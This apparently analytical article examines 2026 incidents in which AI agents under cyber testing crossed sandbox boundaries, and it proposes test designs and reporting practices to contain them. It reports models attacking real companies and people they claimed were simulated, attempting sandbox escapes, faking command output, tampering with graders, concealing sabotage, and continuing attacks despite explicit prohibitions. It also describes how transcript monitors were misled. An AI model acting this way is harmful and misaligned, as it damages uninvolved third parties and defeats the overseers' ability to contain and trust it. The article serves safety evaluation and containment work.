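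Claude Opus 4.7 never claimed to be in a simulation. Asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, and asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no permission. Evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the site in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of those that included a registration record showing the business was several years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and most of that was only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

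### What a stated belief can prove

All three models went through a boundary that was open because of a mistake by the testers. Mythos 5 said that what it found there was simulated, the research model changed its mind, and Opus 4.7 said the target was real and permitted. The testers' mistake was the same in each case, so the models' beliefs don't determine whether the boundary was open.

In AISI's July test, by contrast, the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. Deliberate internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), though it no longer is. Mythos 5 again wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, so the same model expressed much the same false belief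 whether the connection was open by mistake or on purpose.

A model's beliefs matter for judging its conduct. An agent that has good reason to think a real company is part of the test has made an error, but one that knows the company is real and continues has done something worse. The model's beliefs don't determine whether a boundary was meant to hold, though, because the testers had usually decided that before the model started. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave.

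Models try to work out what their testers intended, and Mythos 5 did it badly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined AISI's incident by resuming the task from edited summaries in a simulated setting. They also asked the model whether the software maintainer it had attacked was a real person. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file for use with Claude in the maintainer's repository, but such files are common among human programmers. In 34%, it reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, which is circular because it depends on the attack being part of the exercise.

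Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments of this sort, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honestly confused models would probably have made some errors in the other direction. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks. Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many training environments are simulations.

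Such reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran a monitor, an AI model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the commands and results. But a model's reasoning can also reveal sabotage that its outputs hide, so discarding it isn't always wise. In an AISI test in which models continued sabotage already present in their history, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older models.

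The most useful parts of a transcript for classifying an incident are those that don't depend on the model's opinion. The commands and their results can show whether an agent escaped by exploiting a flaw or simply connected through an open path. The prompt shows what the testers told the model. If it rules out internet access but the results show a working connection, someone probably made a mistake. But testers can deliberately build a task that looks misconfigured, as Anthropic did after the incidents.

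### A copy of a real failure is a deliberate test

Anthropic wrote new capture-the-flag tasks set on an internet simulated by an AI auditor. The only solution to each task lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. It also wrote ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox.

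AISI separately built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. Four models appear in all three sets of results.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's hacking tasks | Attempted escape, Anthropic's coding tasks | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
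| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Unlike the testers in the incidents at Irregular, the researchers who made these copies put the gap there to see whether the agent would use it. The stated scope still put everything beyond the boundary off limits. The models' commands never ran on a real network. The headline "Mythos 5 tries to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs" would be accurate, but readers could miss that the runs were planned tests in which nothing real was at risk. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) avoids this confusion by including "in simulations" in its title.

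Mythos 5 does badly on all three measures, which is good evidence that its conduct in the real incidents was not down to chance. The exact rates are less reliable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about a third of Anthropic's hacking runs but in 1% or fewer of AISI's. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted a fake identity as misbehaviour, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver an attack. Anthropic's auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of that model's runs filled its memory before they were due to end.

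Even the ranking of models isn't stable. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely model to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. When Anthropic reran the research model's transcript from the point where that model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never backed off, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

More fundamentally, the results may not carry over to the real internet because the model's belief that something was fake was true in the replication but false in the real incidents. The model had expressed such a belief in every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking tasks. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that had correctly detected the simulation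 could produce the same transcript as one that would make the same claim in any environment. Anthropic can't rule out that its auditor revealed the simulation, for instance with "human" messages that sounded machine-written.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, because models can be wrong about this. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. The paper also cites an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, which was real work, contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. The advice is sound for deciding whether a model has a problem, but a misconduct rate measured in a simulation doesn't by itself predict the rate in real use.

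A test can also mislead when the model behaves well. Anthropic made a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, with a message board of notes from other agents. None of the eight production Claude models it tested attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs. In the real attack, hundreds of agents running OpenAI's models wrote to each other over several days, and a scripted message board reproduces little of that.

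### Models that recognise tests

Suspecting that its environment is simulated and suspecting that its behaviour is being checked seem to affect a model in opposite ways. A model that thinks its targets are fake may be more willing to attack them, which makes it look worse than it would be in real use. If it thinks the test is about its alignment, it may hold back and look better.

In AISI's 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra usually recognised the simulation, and in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra attempted to deliver an attack in 32% of runs, but it is hard to say what it would have done if it had believed the results.

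Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models were much more aware that they might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models scored so well because they are better aligned or because they are better at recognising the test.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview seemed more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6. In November, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected newer figures from Anthropic's safety reports. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal activity linked recognition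 of the test to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three models released shortly before it. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know in which direction to correct the results.

A model can recognise that it is in a test and still not know which of the test's boundaries are meant to hold. In every one of the incidents at Irregular, Claude correctly believed it was in a test but was wrong about how far the test extended.

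### Does telling a model the scope spoil the measurement?

Telling a model which systems are in scope could make the test measure whether the model follows instructions, when the testers wanted to see its own judgement.

A fresh reminder of the boundaries can hide a model's tendency to cross them, but the effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's transcript from points close to harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Long tests run for hundreds of turns, so a single statement at the start is unlikely to hide a strong tendency to go out of scope.

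AISI's evidence supports the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, making it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The original prompt had also named the networks in scope, but Mythos 5 went outside them.

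Users often forget to give a model guidance, so it is useful to measure what the model does without any. A scope statement spoils that measurement. It affects a measurement of hacking skill much less, provided the task has a solution within the scope. But without a scope statement, if Opus 4.7 writes that it has permission to attack a company and nobody has told it otherwise, a reader can't easily tell whether this was a reckless assumption or a fair guess.

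Giving the model false information about its environment is worse than giving it none. The prompts in Irregular's tests wrongly said there was no internet access, and it is hard to tell how much of Claude's behaviour came from that claim. In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues ran the same task with and without an accurate scope statement, which measures both skill and restraint without misleading the model about where it is.

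## How should a test be designed to keep the two kinds of boundary apart?

Testers can build an environment so that where an agent ends up shows which boundary it crossed, regardless of what the agent believed. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can escape a badly configured container. The agent's commands run in that container, which has the planted weakness (B1). The container runs inside a virtual machine called range-1, and the barrier between range-1 and the physical computer is meant to hold (B2). SandboxEscapeBench nests its barriers the same way.

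A private network connects range-1 to a package mirror, an internal copy of the public package registries. The mirror is the only network path out of the test (B3). The written scope allows the agent to attack only range-1 (B4). To see whether the agent respects that rule, the tester adds a second machine, range-2, with a folder that anyone on the private network can open.

The tester then puts a marker behind each boundary. A marker is a random string of characters, newly generated for each run so that no agent can guess it or find it in the benchmark's published code.

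| Boundary | Tester's intention | Where the marker is | What it means if the agent obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, the container | Planted to be crossed | In a file on range-1, outside the container | Planned escape |
| B2, the virtual machine | Meant to hold | In a file on the physical computer | Real escape |
| B3, the package mirror | Meant to hold | On a small server beyond the mirror | Real escape if the agent defeated the mirror's controls, misconfiguration if the mirror let anyone through |
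| B4, the written scope | Meant to hold, but only as a rule | In the open folder on range-2 | Out-of-scope action |

The tester tells the agent only about the B1 marker, which is the flag. The other three markers are in ordinary-looking files, and the tester gets an alert if anything opens one of those files.

Naming the marker an agent obtained is clearer than saying it "reached the host", which could mean crossing either B1 or B2. An agent that returns with the B1 and B4 markers has shown skill and broken a rule, but it stayed inside the test. An agent with the B3 marker but not the B2 marker probably left through the network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The B2 marker makes the others harder to interpret, because an agent that controls the physical computer may be able to read everything on it. The tester then needs to know the order in which the agent collected the markers.

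Markers work only as part of a wider design. A marker shows where an agent got to, but not how it got there. For example, some agents in SandboxEscapeBench reached the right file by logging in with a default password. A missing marker also proves little, since an agent can cross a boundary without finding the file, or crash the virtual machine without reading anything.

### Keep planted flaws out of shared infrastructure

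An agent that gets past B1 may control all of range-1, so range-1 shouldn't hold passwords or storage that any other test uses. Since the planted flaw is a bad setting in one container, the tester can keep all the other software fully patched.

The mirror is a greater risk because every agent needs it. OpenAI hadn't planted the flaws in its package proxy. Many agents used that proxy with the same credential, so a flaw found by one agent could help all the others. OpenAI's technical report describes an attack that could have made a containment failure look like a planned success. An agent replaced the software image for one of the targets in CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, which was kept in the proxy's storage. If OpenAI had started the tampered target, it would have run the agent's code, and the agent could have used it to complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded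 the replacement.

Shared storage also preserves what earlier agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model searched a readable part of the proxy's storage and found a signing key and forging code left over from earlier attacks. They used these to regain administrator access.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, addresses this problem for advanced AI, including today's agents, which it calls "super intelligence". It recommends using infrastructure only once where possible and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. In the example, each run would get its own mirror, loaded with packages in advance and deleted afterwards.

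### Test the containment boundaries before each run

Before the agent starts, the tester can try to reach the internet, the physical computer and the B3 marker from inside the container. All of these attempts should fail. The check takes little time and would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests.

Testing for an open connection directly is also much more efficient than waiting for an agent to misbehave. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a rehearsal of 100 full runs would have had less than a 1% chance of producing one. But the path existed whether or not an agent used it, so a single connection attempt from an affected environment could have found it.

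A connection attempt won't reveal an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's rebuilt proxy, so Anthropic asks outside testers to let the model attack the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely, and the sandbox has no internet access.

During this rehearsal, B2 and B3 are targets, although nobody has planted a weakness in them. An agent that gets through them has done what the tester asked, and another barrier then has to contain it. Anthropic recommends a second sandbox around the first. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

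One successful check doesn't cover later runs, because people keep changing the systems around a test. OpenAI writes that accidental gaps can come from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Anthropic wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

### Confirm that the task can be solved within scope

The tester should run a reference solution that attacks only range-1, using the agent's container and permissions. If it fails, the agent may have no legitimate way to finish the task. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

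Broken tasks are common even at companies that look for them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The share of broken hacking tests may differ, since these were training environments.

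The tester should check that range-1 responds throughout the run, not only at the start, because two of Anthropic's models lost their targets partway through a run. If range-1 stops responding, the tester should end the run. The agent should also be free to stop and report that the task seems broken.

ScopeBench is an exception because it measures restraint by giving agents tasks with no permitted solution. Such a test deliberately pushes agents towards a boundary, so it should run in an environment with no route to real systems.

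### Use names and addresses that belong to nobody

The organisations that run the internet's naming system have set aside endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register for a real website. They have also reserved ranges of numerical addresses for private networks, and the public internet doesn't carry traffic to those addresses. If Irregular's fictional company had used a name ending in ".test", an agent looking it up on the open internet would have found nothing.

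Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised this remedy in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said Irregular had given three explanations for the clash: its own oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the fact that new domains constantly appear. Rechecking directly addresses only the last. A reserved domain ending would prevent the clash in all three cases.

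The disadvantage of a name ending in ".test" is that the agent can infer its surroundings are artificial. A tester who needs a realistic name can register the domain and keep control of it. Neither method prevents the fictional company from sharing its name with a real business that uses a different domain, so the example still depends on B3.

### State the scope as an instruction

Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, which would make the second sentence false.

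In the example, the prompt would allow the agent to attack range-1 and download packages from the mirror. It would forbid the agent to attack the mirror, open files on any other machine or contact anyone outside the test. AISI's prompt in July had no rule against contacting anyone outside the test.

OpenAI has some evidence that instructions help. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, it compared the plain prompts it uses for research models with the prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. Agents with the Codex set-up compromised out-of-scope infrastructure less than 1% as often as those with the plain prompts. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, but OpenAI also changed the software, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

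Instructions can't replace barriers, however. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 occasionally continued an attack even after reading an explicit prohibition. A tester should therefore rely on a written rule alone only to protect things whose loss would be acceptable, such as the folder on range-2.

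### Keep records where the agent can't change them

A tester who has only the transcript may be relying on a record the agent has altered. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide how they had obtained a flag, for example by tampering with their outputs or putting malicious code into the container that graded them. METR also found transcripts in which agents had faked the output of commands.

The example needs a second record from outside the sandbox. A network gateway beyond the mirror logs every connection, and the physical computer logs every attempt to open the B2 marker. Both send their logs to separate storage, and no machine the agent might control has a password for it. If the gateway logged a connection that doesn't appear in the transcript, the tester would know that at least one of the records was faulty.

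### Decide in advance when to stop

OpenAI's on-call staff let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. A rule written before the test would have left less to their judgement.

In the example, obtaining the B1 marker ends the run as a success. Obtaining the B4 marker also ends the run, and the tester records an out-of-scope action, but other runs can continue. If the B2 or B3 marker turns up, the tester stops every run that depends on the same kind of barrier and doesn't restart them until someone has found and closed the route.

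NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this sort of policy, with set responses to defined scenarios and automatic enforcement. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

The software error in Anthropic's January incident showed that the stop mechanism needs testing too. The Australian guidance includes testing emergency shutdowns and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

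### Why monitoring is hard when attacks are expected

Both people and software can mistake the attacks that a hacking test is supposed to produce for problems. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate attacks this way. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to report, and testing a model before release involves at least thousands of simulations.

Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 goes out of scope and each run contains 500 actions. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every out-of-scope run. If staff instead read a random 1% of runs in full, they would have a 99% chance of missing any given out-of-scope run.

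Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling testing services. That is a fair criticism of Irregular, but the problem is still hard.

Checking an action's target is much simpler than judging whether the action looks like an attack. In the example, even an alarming exploit is normal if it targets range-1. A harmless-looking request to any address other than range-1 or the mirror is abnormal. A rule that checks only destinations should produce few false alarms on a closed network. The markers should also produce few, because normal work never requires an agent to open the ones behind B2, B3 and B4.

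But a destination rule misses abuse of a permitted route, such as OpenAI's package proxy. To catch that, a monitor has to check the agent's requests against what the test permits. Anthropic tells its partners to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. For its own evaluations, it has built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

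AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. A test with open internet access depends more heavily on monitoring, since an agent may have a legitimate reason to contact almost any address.

### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular and AISI have both argued that some tests need a live internet connection. AISI gave its agents one in July to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Irregular says threat scenarios are less realistic without one, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

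The main argument for full isolation is that a live internet connection puts other people at risk. The companies that agents broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in any test. Insurance Journal notes that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware and other software under test can't cause damage elsewhere. Internet access can also spoil the measurement, as it did when Kimi K3 looked up the answers.

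The case for isolation is stronger for the tests that went wrong in 2026. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but a package mirror can supply many of them. Irregular's scenario involved a fictional company, so the real internet contained no true information about it.

Realism matters more when a test depends on the real internet, but the parts of the internet that add the most realism are often the ones where an agent can do the most damage. For example, a tester might want to know whether an agent can find passwords that people have leaked by accident and use them to break in. Using those passwords would harm their owners, so even this test would need to simulate the break-in.

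Isolation can make a task impossible if the task needs a file that nobody copied into the sandbox. OpenAI's troubles began with an agent that couldn't reach some online files. A tester who seals the environment therefore has to work out what the reference solution needs and load it in advance. The tester also has to seal the package mirror, or it can become a way out, as OpenAI's proxy did.

The middle course is to allow narrow internet access when someone can justify it. AISI now says that granting internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". Anthropic's default is no internet access. If a test of an unreleased model may need it, the company and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs. OpenAI bars its high-risk workloads from the internet, except for a service that supplies stored copies of online content. Other research workloads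 can get live content through this service on a case-by-case basis. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

A short allowlist can still permit a lot if it includes a site like GitHub. Limiting agents to reading web pages would help, but some websites perform actions when a visitor opens a link. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent had a public screenshot service send requests on its behalf and read the replies from the resulting image.

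Before making any exception, a tester can check whether a stored copy would work as well. If the agent in the example needed a software manual, the tester could put a copy on the mirror and leave B3 closed.

### What the testers have changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

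Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and resumed external testing under its new rules.

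OpenAI, whose agents had defeated barriers that were meant to hold, has made the most extensive changes to its infrastructure. It removed the package proxy from the research system where the agents had been running. High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding computer cluster, so an agent that defeats one set should still face the other. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which work much like the hidden markers in the example, and automated checks that its controls still function.

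For tests by outside companies, OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, handles requests for internet access and sets stop conditions.

Irregular disabled the affected scenario, expanded its manual review of model behaviour and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also says it has fixed the problems behind the incidents, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details. So an outsider can't tell whether Irregular now checks every environment for an open connection before a run, which is the change that would have mattered most.

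Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular gave no publication date and doesn't appear to have released the paper by early December 2026.

### Is there a shared standard?

The closest thing to one is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. Several match the design rules above, including stating the scope, restricting the network, testing the controls first and preparing to stop agents quickly.

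Other bodies have been more general or are still at an early stage. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published a best-practice document in July that leaves the configuration of sandboxes to other guidance. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, without seeking to impose requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, concerns training more than testing. It contains early guidelines and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

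The definition of a "control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA also helps to separate planted boundaries from real ones. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Breaking out through B1 wouldn't count, because the tester asked for it. Getting past B2 or B3 during the main test would count, and a serious breach of B4 could. If the tester discovered an open path beyond B3 before any agent had used it, that could be a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without causing one.

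## How should boundaries be labelled before a test and reported after it?

Whether an event counts as a control incident depends on what the tester had asked the agent to do and what limits had been set. Outsiders usually learn both from an announcement the tester writes afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview left readers unsure whether the company was relying on the network limit that the model got past. One line in a dated list of boundaries, written before the test, would have made this clear.

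Such a list could be called a boundary register. The name and format are a proposal, not an existing standard, but parts of the idea have precedents. Siddik recommends that testers specify their containment assumptions and test the limits on an agent's privileges and outgoing traffic. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a sandbox by eight components, including its boundary and the risk that remains despite the controls. The paper argues that any claim based on a test needs a description of the apparatus as well as a preserved record of the run. A boundary register would supply the boundary section of that description.

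### What goes into the register

The register has an entry for each boundary. Here is the register for the example of an agent that has to break out of a badly configured container on a virtual machine called range-1.

| Field | B1, the container | B2, the virtual machine | B3, the package mirror | B4, the written scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended state | Planted to be crossed | Meant to hold | Meant to hold, apart from serving packages | Meant to hold, but only as a rule |
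| Enforcement | Container software with one bad setting left in | Fully patched hypervisor | A separate mirror for each run, loaded in advance, with no route to the internet | None, since the folder on range-2 is open |
| Check before the run | A reference solution gets the flag through the bad setting | Attempts to reach the physical computer fail | Attempts to reach the internet and the B3 marker fail | The reference solution works without touching range-2 |
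| Instructions to the agent | Escape and retrieve the flag | Attack only range-1 | Download packages, but don't attack the mirror or contact anyone outside | Attack only range-1 and open no files on other machines |
| Person responsible | Test designer | Infrastructure engineer | Network engineer | Test designer |
| What counts as a crossing | The agent obtains the B1 marker by any route | The agent obtains the B2 marker, runs code on the physical computer or crashes it | Any traffic from the test arrives beyond the mirror | The agent opens a file on range-2 or attacks anything except range-1 |

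A real register would give people's names instead of job titles and identify the model, the test version and the run dates.

A boundary can be in one of five states, but testers can list only three as intentions in the register before a test: planted to be crossed, meant to hold, and deliberately open. They can't list a boundary as open by mistake, because they don't know about the mistake. "Never specified" shouldn't appear either, since writing an entry forces someone to decide. If an agent crosses a boundary that isn't in the register, the tester should report it as never specified rather than choose another state in hindsight.

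An entry for an open path should state what the path is for. NIST describes a coding benchmark that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. Some agents used the connection to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, which already contained the fix. Those lookups would count as crossing a boundary if the label were "internet access: open for installing the listed packages", but not if it were only "internet access: open".

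A tester also has to decide beforehand which crashes count as crossings. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in at least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal hacking benchmarks, agents got credit for crashing the target server when they should have exploited a particular flaw. In the example, crashing range-1 is a failed run, but crashing the physical computer counts as crossing B2 because the effect got past a barrier that the tester relied on.

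When two companies share a test, someone from each should approve every entry in the register. Anthropic and Irregular apparently had different ideas about internet access, and an entry reading "internet: meant to be blocked" with two names beside it would probably have exposed the disagreement. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on set-ups, which could produce something close to a register.

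The field for checks limits what the tester can claim afterwards. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. The same principle applies to containment. A tester who examined B2 thoroughly but never tried B3 can say that the virtual machine held, but not that the test was contained.

### Why the register has to come before the run

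A label chosen after a run is weak evidence of what anyone intended, because by then the tester knows which label would look best. A company might prefer to call an embarrassing break-out an exercise, and its staff might honestly remember having doubted the barrier all along.

Other fields deal with this problem through preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to say beforehand which results would change their conclusions, to guard against "goal-post shifting". *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) is a proposed protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

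The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) also calls preregistration best practice. Its *Best Practice* document describes this as approving the experiments and even draft reports of the results before anyone starts to set up the model. Draft reports would be especially useful for containment. The tester would write the sentence to publish if an agent obtains the B2 marker before the test, when there is no reason yet to avoid the word "escape".

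Testers will still need to change the register, because environments change and people find unintended paths. They can add a new dated version and keep the old one. If a tester finds an unintended path after 80 runs and decides to leave it in as a challenge, the new version lists it as planted from run 81, and the first 80 runs keep their original label. McCaslin and colleagues take a similar view of preregistered interpretations, which a developer may change as long as it says so.

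### How a hash can prove the date

Publishing the whole register before a test could give away the planted weakness, so the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to construct a second file with the same string.

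Before the first run, the tester finishes the register, adds a long random string to the end and publishes a hash of the result. After the test, the tester releases the register and the random string. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the register existed in exactly that form when the tester published the hash.

Without the random string, an outsider might be able to guess the contents. With four boundaries and three possible states for each, there are only 81 combinations. Someone who knew the rest of the wording could quickly compute all 81 hashes and see which one matched.

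A tester can also hash each entry separately, with its own random string. The tester can then release the entry for B2 after an incident and keep the one for B1 secret, so the planted weakness can still be used in later tests.

The hash has to appear somewhere the tester can't backdate it. A public timestamping service, or an email to a regulator or another outside body, is better than the tester's own website, where the tester controls the dates.

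The same technique can protect the records of the run. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a design for testing AI systems under regulatory supervision, requires an audit trail that nobody can alter, because the results are useful as evidence only if an authority can verify that they didn't change between the run and the report. If the tester publishes a hash of the logs as soon as the run ends, later edits will be detectable. The hash won't reveal changes that an agent made to the logs during the run.

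### What a hash can't prove

A hash shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text was true. A tester could write that B2 was fully patched without having checked, and the hash would still match.

The register might also be incomplete. If nobody thought of the connection between the package mirror and the internet, the register has no entry for it, and the hash only confirms that the entry was missing. The missing entry is still useful after an incident, because it shows that the tester hadn't planned for an agent to use that route.

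A dishonest tester could prepare two registers, one labelling B2 a containment boundary and the other labelling it planted, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the register that suits the result. Numbering the hashes in one public series per test makes this harder, because readers can ask about any number whose register was not revealed. An outside body that receives every hash could also check for unrevealed registers.

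Finally, a tester can publish the hash and never release the register. The hash alone contains no usable information, so the tester should also announce a release date or name the person who will get the register if something goes wrong. Checking whether the register is true requires access to the people and systems involved.

### Which words to use in the report

After the run, the register determines which term fits.

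| Term | When to use it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned escape | The agent defeated a working technical boundary that contained a planted weakness | The agent breaks out of the container |
| Real escape | The agent defeated a working technical boundary that the testers relied on | The agent exploits a flaw in the hypervisor and reaches the physical computer |
| Misconfiguration | A setup error left a boundary missing or weaker than the testers believed | A network change connects the mirror to the internet and nobody notices |
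| Out-of-scope action | The agent did something it had no authority to do, whether or not a barrier stood in the way | The agent opens the folder on range-2 |

A misconfiguration is an error made by the testers, not by the agent. The word is confusing at B1, where the planted flaw is a bad setting. In a report about containment, "planted weakness" is a clearer name for that flaw because the tester knew about it, although a security engineer would naturally call it a misconfiguration.

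Some events need two terms. In the Irregular cases, "misconfiguration" describes how the agents got internet access, and "out-of-scope actions" describes their attacks on real companies. Readers told only about the misconfiguration may think the event was just a technical fault, while those told only about the attacks may assume that the agents broke out.

Reports should also say who opened a path and whether they did so knowingly. Irregular's post says both that internet access "was unintentionally made available" and that it "was enabled". The first wording describes a mistake, but the second could also describe a decision, and neither identifies the person or company responsible. Similarly, "the tester relied on this barrier" is better than "the barrier was meant to hold", because the latter is also true of a barrier in a game.

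If the tester doesn't yet know how the agent got out, the report should list the cause as undetermined. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI gave a route and a motive that it later had to revise.

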